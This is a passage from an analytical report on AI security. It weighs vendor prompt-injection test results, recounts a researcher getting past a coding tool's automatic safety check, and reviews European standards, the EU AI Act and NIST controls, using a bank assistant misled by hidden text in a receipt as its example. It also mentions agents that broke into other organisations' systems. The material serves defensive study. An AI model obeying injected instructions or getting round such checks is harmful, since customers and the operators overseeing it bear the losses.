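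The two ways of counting give different impressions. In the coding test, only 0.56 per cent of 8,000 attempts succeeded, but those roughly 45 successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. In the second test, all of the 15 or so successes came from a single scenario. A low average attack rate can therefore hide one task on which the model fails repeatedly, and if the bank's assistant performs that task, the average understates the bank's risk.

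OpenAI has made similar progress. It trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In one OpenAI comparison, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection in the company's own tests rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, cutting the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Those tests also used GPT-Red, so they resemble the training. On a separate set of attacks from Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

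OpenAI's 8.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 2.0 per cent that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, although both figures are for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI's figure comes from 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's from 1,130. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 27.0 per cent in one report and 20.0 per cent in the other, so the score depends on the test as well as the model.

### Whether the pessimism still holds

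The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats zero successful attacks across the browser test's 129 scenarios as a possible turning point. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, the result would be compatible with a successful attack in about 2 per cent of such scenarios. Real attackers will also look for situations the testers did not include.

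An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested Auto Mode, a setting in the coding tool Claude Code that replaces permission prompts with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom David C thanks for discussions about the NCSC article, then succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, on a small sample, with an attack that never told the model to do anything harmful. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, treats the 0.00 per cent figure as honestly reported but narrow, which seems right.

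More attack data does not necessarily help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, has produced successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its claim fits the other results.

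The low figures are all consistent with David C's statement that developers may never mitigate prompt injection totally. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls prevention impossible in the general case but says that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A reader objected in the comments that the impossibility is unproven, because although models that process one undifferentiated stream of tokens may always be open to confusion, other architectures seem possible. That is a fair correction to Schneier, but it doesn't affect David C's more careful wording. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, so the companies with falling attack rates don't dispute the point.

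The attack success rate affects how much the remaining risk matters. If a fraudster sends the bank 10,000 doctored receipts and 0.2 per cent of them work, which is Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, about 20 customers get bad advice. At Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7 per cent on Gray Swan's older benchmark, about 470 would. The two rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only illustrative. The bank might accept 20 failures for advice that an employee can correct, but not for payments that nobody can recover.

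A bank that relies on a model's resistance to prompt injection also has to retest it whenever the model changes, and a more capable model is not always safer. In Anthropic's browser test without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7 per cent against the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. A rule that refunds go only to the card that made the payment works equally well with either model.

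## The European standard for AI security and the EU AI Act

The NCSC can advise the bank to restrict where refunds go, but it can't require the bank to do so. Since December 2025, a voluntary European standard has set out much of the earlier advice as numbered provisions that an auditor can check one at a time. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its cybersecurity rule for AI systems consists of a few general sentences, covers only some systems and will not apply before December 2027.

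### The British code and the surveys behind it

The standard began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document with 13 principles, each divided into provisions. The code builds on the 2023 guidelines, and the government intended it from the start as the basis for an international standard. In the consultation on the draft, support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent.

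Some of the evidence that companies needed a code came from the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It commissioned telephone interviews with 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of the 239 that already used AI, 47 per cent had no security practices specifically for it and 13 per cent were unsure.

These figures don't describe British business as a whole. Interviewers called 10,924 businesses to get 350 interviews, and the sample deliberately overrepresented medium-sized and large firms. Some respondents also had little to protect. ChatGPT was the most common product, and 14 per cent of businesses that neither had nor planned AI-specific practices said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. A firm that uses a chatbot to edit its brochures may need little beyond its ordinary security policy. Of the businesses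 surveyed, 90 per cent had at least one general arrangement for managing cyber risk.

More worryingly, 39 per cent of respondents said they did not expect AI companies to build particular security features into their products, and 33 per cent were unsure. AI companies have less commercial reason to add protections that their customers don't ask for.

A newer UK government survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), collected data between August and December 2025. A summary on the business advice site nibusinessinfo, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31 per cent of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24 per cent of those had security measures for it. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law blog Alston Privacy. The 24 per cent is not comparable with the higher figure from 2024, because the group includes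 businesses that were only considering AI.

### From code to European standard

The government submitted its code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The specification contains 13 principles and 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI then put the text through its approval procedure for full European standards and adopted it on 8 December 2025.

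The result is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It is 16 pages long, still has 13 principles and 72 provisions, and keeps most of the British wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This gives companies in different countries a common text, but following it is voluntary.

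The standard can still become binding through contracts. One provision recommends that organisations make sure their outside providers follow it too, so a bank that adopts the standard might write it into its agreement with an AI company.

### "Shall", "should" and who is responsible

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company that ignores a "shall" can't truthfully claim to meet the standard, but it breaks no law. Of the 72 provisions, which cover five phases of a system's life, 49 contain "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

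| Phase | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Example of what ETSI asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 26 | 18 | Assess AI-specific risks before using an outside component |
| Secure development | 31 | 22 | Keep an inventory of models, data and other assets |
| Secure deployment | 5 | 4 | Tell users how the system will use and store their data |
| Secure maintenance | 8 | 3 | Log what the system and its users do |
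| Secure end of life | 2 | 2 | Delete data securely when retiring a model |

All six provisions on the supply chain contain a requirement ("shall"), compared with two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring. ETSI is therefore stricter about inventories, assessments and records than about several measures that would show whether a system resists attack. For example, organisations must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them.

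ETSI assigns most duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who run one. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data. An organisation can have several of these roles. The company that supplies the bank's model is a developer, and so is the bank, because it built an assistant around that model. The bank is also the system operator, and the department that controls access to customers' records would be a data custodian. Under the 2023 guidelines, the bank was only a provider. ETSI's division makes it easier to tell who was responsible for a duty, provided that the bank assigns each one to a named employee.

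### Provisions on threats, outputs and permissions

ETSI says AI needs a separate standard because of risks such as "data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection" and because of differences in how organisations manage data. The standard requires developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Developers and operators should also include attacks specific to AI in their threat modelling, such as attempts to infer sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs.

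Prompt injection appears by name only in the introduction, but the requirement to withstand attacks covers it because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. No LLM can fully meet this requirement on its own, and ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. The bank can best interpret the requirement as applying to the whole system, so that a doctored receipt may fool the model but must not give access to another customer's account.

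The provisions on outputs are weak. ETSI defines guardrails as predefined rules that "control and limit an AI system's outputs and behaviours", which is broad enough to include limits on actions, but no provision requires guardrails. The word appears only once in the provisions, in a list of what a developer's documentation should include, so ETSI has dropped even the 2023 guidelines' conditional advice to provide effective guardrails.

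Developers should also check that outputs don't help users reverse engineer a model or give them "unintended influence over the system". But ETSI does not mention encoding or validating output before another program uses it, which is the main remedy OWASP recommends. A bank could follow the standard closely and still display the assistant's drafts on a web page without encoding or validating them.

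ETSI sets much firmer requirements for what a system can do. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data, its permissions shall be "only provided as required for functionality" and risk-assessed. Developers shall also manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need, such as a model's ability to process images when the application uses only text.

### How the bank could show compliance

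For the provision on permissions, the bank would list every tool the assistant can use, the data each tool can access and why the assistant needs it. An auditor could compare the list with the database settings, read the risk assessment and ask the lookup service for another customer's account. A logged refusal would be strong evidence because the auditor can repeat the test. The bank still has some freedom in defining "functionality", though. The provision does not forbid the assistant from paying large refunds without approval if the bank decides that this is part of the assistant's job.

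Another provision requires the AI company to tell the bank about threats that a developer can't resolve, and the bank to tell its customers. For prompt injection, the evidence would be the AI company's notice, the threat model the bank updated in response, and the warning customers see when they attach a document. ETSI recommends that such warnings include actions people can take. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would hardly help the customer with the doctored receipt, but advice to call only the number printed on her card might protect her from the fraudster.

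Testing is harder to judge from documents. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test a system before deployment. A useful report would name the model version, the attacks tried, how often each succeeded and what happened after the bank made changes, but ETSI does not specify any of this. It recommends independent testers but doesn't require them, so the bank's own staff could try ten well-known injections, record that all ten failed and file the report. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating systems against the standard, but organisations do not have to use it.

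### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act's cybersecurity rule applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are systems for sensitive purposes such as education, employment and law enforcement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) mentions evaluating a person's creditworthiness as an example. The rule therefore probably wouldn't cover the bank's assistant while it explains charges and opens disputes, but probably would if the bank let it decide who gets a loan.

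The rule itself is short. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Protections for AI-specific weaknesses must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of several kinds:

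- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make a model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- attacks that exploit flaws in a model

The list does not name prompt injection, but hidden text in a loan applicant's bank statement would fit the description of an input designed to make the model err. The rule less clearly covers an authorised user who jailbreaks the system, because it refers to unauthorised third parties. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to the Act's concept of cybersecurity than to robustness.

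Like "if necessary" in the 2023 guidelines, "where appropriate" lets the provider decide first which defences it needs. Some flexibility is sensible, since a provider that never retrains its model on user feedback does not need a defence against poisoned feedback. But this is a legal duty, so a regulator can later disagree with the provider's decision, and the provider could be fined.

Nolte and colleagues find further ambiguities. The AI Act classes accidental problems under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, while the EU's older Cybersecurity Act includes both under cybersecurity. If a credit system misreads a blurred payslip, the AI Act treats that as a robustness problem, but if an applicant altered the payslip to cause the same error, it is a cybersecurity problem. The AI Act also does not define "lifecycle" or what it means for performance to be "consistent".

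They also point out that Article 15 regulates whole systems, whereas machine-learning research mostly studies models. This difference could make the research harder to apply, but regulating the whole system should help a provider whose model can still be manipulated, because controls around the model also count towards compliance.

### Duties for the most capable models

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, such as by protecting the model's files from theft and securing the data centre that holds them.

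The bank benefits if its supplier has this duty, because the model would be harder for an intruder to steal or alter. But the supplier can fulfil the duty and still leave the bank's assistant vulnerable to a doctored receipt. The bank controls the tools and data through which a manipulated answer can cause a financial loss.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 15 was originally due to apply to high-risk systems used for sensitive purposes from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed this by 16 months. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing costs. The rules for the most capable models had already begun to apply, and the amendments did not change their start date.

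| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 15, for sensitive purposes such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 applies to systems placed on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it suits security poorly because attackers can find new ways into a system whose design has stayed the same. A bank that launched a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep it outside Article 15 for years, though it might have to argue about whether a change was significant, for example if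 its supplier replaced the underlying model.

The same amendments contain EU legislators' clearest statement on output guardrails, although it concerns content safety. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system was not intended for this can avoid the ban by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, suggest measures such as output controls, prompt guardrails and content filters.

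According to the recitals, these safeguards should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. This test is more useful than a requirement for "effective" guardrails because the provider needs evidence that the safeguards work. Article 15 sets no equivalent test for an assistant that discloses another customer's balance.

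### Which standard gives a presumption of conformity

A provider can reduce the uncertainty in Article 15 by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose and cited in the EU's *Official Journal*. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that systems developed to these standards receive a legal presumption of conformity. Regulators start by assuming that the provider has met the requirements the standard covers.

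Being a European standard does not by itself give ETSI's EN 304 223 this status. The Commission asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. EN 304 223 lists the Act only as background reading and has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's articles. A bank that followed all 72 provisions would have useful records to show a regulator, but it would have the presumption of conformity only if the Commission later cited the standard.

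The intended standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements is prEN 18282. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026, more than a year after the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025. Germany's standards body, DIN, accepted comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the draft as not harmonised, and the draft's cover warns against calling it a European standard yet. Providers can use the draft to prepare, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

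The draft is considerably longer than ETSI's standard and, unlike it, covers only AI-specific security, leaving servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. For each kind of attack that Article 15 names, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its separate clause on threats to generative models, including LLMs, is only about a page long, compared with more than ten pages for the clauses on the other attacks.

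CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the approval process for some AI standards. Under a decision they call exceptional and temporary, a standard can skip the formal vote if the response to the public enquiry is positive (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the enquiry are then addressed only in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, providers might rely on a weak test before anyone corrects it, even if a security researcher had found the weakness in the draft. The alternative is more delay, which would leave providers to interpret Article 15 without a standard.

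### The case for a baseline

According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission wanted the AI Act to cover accuracy and robustness so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". Its impact assessment considered the objection that such rules might be unnecessary, and accepted that companies must make their products work anyway, just as the bank already has good reasons to keep fraudsters out.

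The argument is at least as good for security. A customer who would notice useless answers can't tell whether an assistant would obey hidden text in a receipt, and if it did, much of the harm would fall on her and not on the AI company. DSIT found that many businesses expected no particular security features from AI suppliers, which suggests that buyers will not always demand protection. A detailed baseline at least gives them questions to ask.

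Smaller companies may find even a baseline expensive. ETSI's requirements include AI security training, an asset inventory, a vulnerability disclosure policy, an incident plan and a recovery plan. A large bank probably has most of these and can extend them, but a five-person company would have to create them from scratch. ETSI makes no general exception for small firms, although it lets operators consider cost when they choose controls.

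The European Union acknowledges in its 2026 amendments that the AI Act's compliance burden has been "heavier than expected". It now lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, submit simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. Their systems still have to meet Article 15. Keeping that requirement seems right, since a stolen customer record does the same damage whatever the supplier's size.

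Overlap with other EU law also adds compliance work. A company that sells credit-scoring software may also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The recitals limit this to requirements that the company's declaration of conformity covers. Without that limit, a provider could use evidence about passwords and software updates to avoid questions about poisoned training data.

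### Compliance without tested security

Even a company that accepts the cost could comply on paper and remain easy to attack. The ETSI standard requires testing but sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and it cites no measurements of how much its provisions reduce successful attacks. Its requirement that systems withstand attacks should rule out an assistant that obeys the instructions in one out of five doctored receipts, but auditors have no agreed test for failing such an assistant.

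The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that provision doesn't mention cybersecurity. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but they don't have to declare how often attacks succeeded in testing. A bank comparing two credit-scoring products could therefore see which made fewer errors on ordinary applications, but not which was easier to manipulate.

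The CEN and CENELEC draft may improve on this. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and it has clauses on adversarial testing, red teaming, acceptance criteria, and what testers should assume an attacker knows. The last of these is particularly important because published defences have a poor record.

The draft also allows for the immaturity of the field. It does not guarantee protection against every possible attack, and current research could not support such a guarantee. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This exception could also excuse a provider that did not want to pay for better protection. The risk will depend largely on whether assessors test the substitute or only read the justification.

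## NIST's security controls for AI systems

NIST is adapting an existing catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, for AI, whereas Europe's standards bodies wrote new documents. Auditors already know the catalogue, US federal agencies must use it, and many companies have adopted it voluntarily. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of "overlays" to explain how the controls apply to AI systems. By early December 2026 it had not published a full draft of any of them, but an outline from January 2026 gives a good idea of how they would work.

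### Controls, baselines and overlays

A control in SP 800-53 is a short statement of something an organisation does to protect a system. Each has an identifier, such as AC-06 for least privilege. Some controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, for example how often it scans for vulnerabilities. Many have optional enhancements, numbered in brackets. Every control has a discussion that explains it but adds no requirements.

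No organisation needs the whole catalogue, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, provides starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to one technology, industry or kind of system. As Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explain in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, an overlay can add, change or remove controls and fill in their blanks, and anyone can write one. NIST already has overlays for email systems and supply chain risks.

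Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". They also complain that existing AI security guidelines are often very high-level, and want guidance that different assessors can apply consistently. That is a fair criticism of the 2023 international guidelines, whose clause on "effective guardrails" gives an assessor almost nothing to check. The overlays would be voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

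Under the proposed four-step method, an organisation identifies how it uses AI, assesses the risks of that use, selects and adapts controls for them, and compares these with the controls it already has. For the risk that someone tampers with a model, Pillitteri and Vassilev list eleven possible controls that were already in the catalogue, including least privilege, integrity checks and supply chain reviews. A bank that followed the method might find that it checks the integrity of its software files but not its model files.

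### The five use cases

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the kinds of AI use the overlays will address. Its examples of predictive AI include reviewing CVs and deciding on credit. According to ExecutiveGov, the concept paper's example of an agent is an office assistant that creates calendar entries.

| Use case | Scope | Planned volume | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Adapting and using an LLM or assistant | IR 8605B | Description only |
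| Predictive AI | Using and fine-tuning models that forecast or classify | IR 8605A | Annotated outline |
| Single agent | One system that plans and acts with limited supervision | IR 8605D | Description only |
| Multi-agent | Several agents that coordinate their actions | IR 8605D | Description only |
| AI developers | Controls for organisations that build models | IR 8605C | Description only |

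The bank's customer-support assistant doesn't fit neatly into any of these use cases. The generative use case that Pillitteri and Vassilev presented covered an organisation's staff using an LLM to summarise documents or analyse data, whereas the bank's users are members of the public. The assistant also looks up accounts and opens disputes, so it is partly an agent, and the model that checks identity documents is predictive. NIST expects organisations with several types of AI to combine overlays, so the bank might need three.

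The generative use case treats systems that retrieve only an organisation's own documents separately from those that also search the web. This distinction would help the bank because web searches bring in text written by strangers, which creates a risk of indirect prompt injection.

### Sorting attacks by stage, goal, access and knowledge

To connect controls to AI-specific risks, NIST uses the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2). The taxonomy first separates predictive AI from generative AI. It classifies attacks on predictive AI by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows.

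A fraudster might alter a photograph so that a bank's document checker accepts a false identity. This attack happens at the deployment stage and aims to violate integrity by making the model give the answer the fraudster wants. The fraudster needs control only of the photograph. A dishonest employee could pursue the same goal at the training stage by adding mislabelled photographs to the training data. Restricting who can change that data would defend against the employee but not against the altered photograph. A backdoor attack often involves both stages, with the attacker planting a pattern in the training data and later using it in an input.

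The other main goals are to disrupt the service and to compromise privacy. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" more broadly than most people would, to include confidential details of the model itself. They list six kinds of attacker capability, from control of the source code to the ability to send queries. An attacker can copy a model using queries alone.

Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as everyone else. Grey-box attacks lie between these. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but Vassilev and colleagues recommend white-box analysis to test a system against the worst case. Their definition of white-box attacks includes attackers who know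 which defences are in place.

The generative part of the taxonomy adds misuse as a fourth goal. One kind of attack can serve several goals. Indirect prompt injection, for example, appears under availability, integrity and privacy, because hidden text in a receipt could stop the assistant from using its lookup tool, make it give bad advice or make it leak a balance. Each kind of attack has an identifier, such as "NISTAML.015", which a control can include to identify exactly which risk it addresses.

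On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a new index for them.

### What the taxonomy says about defences

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the known defences can guarantee little. They cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the manipulation, so adding a detector does not avoid the original problem. Another result is that if a generative model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. A third result, which applies directly to output guardrails, is that no model-based detector can prevent every impermissible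 output.

Engineers in aviation and cryptography sometimes use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its specification. Vassilev and colleagues think it could provide much-needed guarantees for neural networks. But it is expensive even for conventional software, and researchers would have to extend it to much larger models that change quickly.

They still recommend testing before release, because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers. They also suggest that developers assume prompt injection will be possible wherever a model reads untrusted input and design applications accordingly, which is close to David C's advice. They deliberately don't say how much risk an organisation should accept.

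*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails. Gödel showed that any sufficiently powerful, consistent system of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev argues that, similarly, no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. In June 2026, NIST presented the proof as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updates. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, updates against each newly discovered adversarial prompt, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly.

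The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it. That time matters in practice. Testers found only one high-risk attack on the final version of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers in about 1,700 hours. The proof also gives the bank little reason to doubt the permission on its lookup service, which refuses other customers' records whatever the prompt.

### Two controls from the January 2026 outline

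NIST (2026) published its annotated outline on predictive AI for discussion at a workshop. It covers two business uses: predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applications. The screening system is more exposed to attack because anyone can send in a CV. NIST adapted 11 controls as examples and named 48 more that it might include.

**Least privilege (AC-06).** The original control allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. In the outline, NIST applies it to models and to the automated pipelines that train them. Organisations should consider giving the training pipeline, the running model and the monitoring software separate identities, each limited to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

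The risks are data poisoning and model poisoning. If the recruiter's screening system used one account for everything, an intruder who took over the part that reads CVs could also change the training data. Giving each component its own account would prevent this, and the logs would record which component had attempted the change. This adaptation works well because the control does not depend on how the model behaves.

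**Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)).** The original enhancement requires an organisation to stop data from leaving without authorisation and to test for this regularly. In an ordinary system, this might mean blocking large transfers to unknown servers, but a model can reveal information through its normal answers. Someone who submitted thousands of invented CVs and recorded the scores could use them to build a copy of the screening model without making any suspicious transfer.

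NIST therefore extends the control to information about the model and its training data that leaks through ordinary use. Tests should look for places where an attacker can supply data that helps to extract more, and how often they are run may depend on how sensitive the data is. This addresses a real weakness, but NIST gives no threshold for how much leakage is too much. Developers need one because almost every useful prediction reveals something about the model, so they can't simply block leakage the way a firewall rule blocks a transfer.

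The outline treats all 11 controls fairly lightly. Five are already in the moderate baseline, so organisations that use that baseline would have to add six. NIST did not change the requirement in any control, and it filled in a blank in only one, vulnerability scanning (RA-05), which it would have organisations repeat after significant changes to a model or pipeline. The rest of the AI-specific advice is in the controls' discussion sections, so an auditor who checked only the requirements could pass an organisation that had ignored it.

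NIST has not yet adapted a control for output guardrails. The nearest candidate is SI-15, information output filtering, which NIST lists for possible inclusion. The existing control requires an organisation to check that a program's output matches the expected content. This is easy for a screening model that should return a score from 0 to 100, but much harder for the free-text replies of the bank's assistant. When NIST writes the generative overlay, it will have to decide whether SI-15 requires checking the format, judging the content with a classifier, or both.

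### Delays and a new name

NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay in the autumn of 2025. In the January outline, it moved the overview volume and the predictive AI overlay to between April and June 2026. It aimed to release the overlays for generative AI, developers and agents after that, in that order, starting in 2026 and finishing in 2027 if it had the resources.

The drafts did not appear on that schedule. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists nothing newer than the January outline. So none of the five use cases has a public draft, and only one has an outline.

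In October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change followed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. NIST left its older documents unchanged, so a complete search requires both names. In SP 800-53, "SI" has long stood for system and information integrity, so the older control SI-15 is unrelated to the new term.

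### Two related NIST documents

SP 800-218A adapts NIST's framework for secure software development to generative AI. It identifies which parts of a model are critical for security and how developers can protect them. NIST plans to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A for the developers' overlay.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, organises advice under the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. It helps organisations set priorities for securing their AI systems, using AI to defend themselves and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays, by contrast, would specify the controls.

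### Reusing audits for systems that learn

NIST's main argument for the overlays is that organisations "don't have to start from scratch", even though securing AI can seem daunting (NIST, 2025). Many already have staff who select SP 800-53 controls and assessors who check them with the companion guide, SP 800-53A. At the bank, the person who audits access to the payroll system could use much the same procedure to audit the assistant's access to customer accounts. A separate AI standard would require new training and might duplicate work.

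Practitioners have also asked for this kind of help. In its August 2025 announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST says it planned the implementation-focused guidelines in response to feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile. NIST has reused its existing work elsewhere too. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, links advice on agent incidents to the Cybersecurity Framework.

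The savings depend on having the existing controls. NIST assumes that an organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. That is reasonable for a federal agency or a large bank, but less so for a small start-up. NIST asked reviewers to suggest other ways to decide which controls to assume are already in place.

A bigger problem is that many controls were written for software whose behaviour engineers can specify. A vulnerability scanner can find a known flaw in a machine-learning library, but it can't detect that the recruiter's model favours CVs containing a particular phrase. One candidate enhancement, SI-10(03), "predictable behavior", concerns how a system responds to invalid input. A web form might respond with an error message, but hidden instructions in a receipt are ordinary text to an LLM, so there may be no invalid input to detect.

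NIST's advice on detecting unauthorised commands (SI-03(08)) has the same problem. NIST suggests examining input for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That can work for a predictive system, whose inputs, such as CVs or sensor readings, should not contain commands. If NIST repeated the comparison in the generative overlay, it would encourage the misunderstanding that David C warned about.

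Some controls deal with learned behaviour better. In its discussion of impact analysis (CM-04), NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and asks organisations to examine that behaviour as well as the software. In its discussion of quality metrics (SA-15(01)), NIST says organisations are not expected to deploy models that miss their own targets, which can include resilience to known attacks. An auditor could compare the test results with a target set beforehand, although an organisation might choose an easy one. The outline has no measurements of how much any adapted control reduces successful attacks.

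The draft Cyber AI Profile has prompted a similar doubt about agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported mixed responses to the draft, even though more than 6,500 people had joined the community that helped develop it. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, objected that the draft had no guidance for complex systems in which one AI directs another. She noted that AI itself sets some of the parameters in such systems.

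Her objection to the profile also matters for the overlays. SP 800-53 requires organisations to record a baseline configuration and control changes to it (CM-02 and CM-03). If one agent rewrites another's instructions for every task, the bank has no stable set of instructions to record. It could still record and control the permissions, tools and spending limits that apply to all the agents. NIST could address this problem in the multi-agent use case, but that belongs to the last planned volume. NIST's request for information on securing agents drew more than 80 substantive responses, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026).

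## The 2026 guidance on AI agents

NIST has left its controls for AI agents until last, but cyber agencies published three other sets of advice on agents in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the longest, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It appeared in May, before several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those disclosures partly prompted the NCSC's interim advice in August and a set of incident practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA in October.

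The bank's assistant is partly an agent already, but suppose the bank wants a disputes agent that handles whole cases. It would read the customer's evidence, write to the shop, decide whether the charge was wrong and pay the refund. If hidden text in a receipt misleads the assistant, a customer gets bad advice, which she may notice, but the same text could lead the disputes agent to pay a refund the bank doesn't owe.

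### Five groups of risk

The May guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

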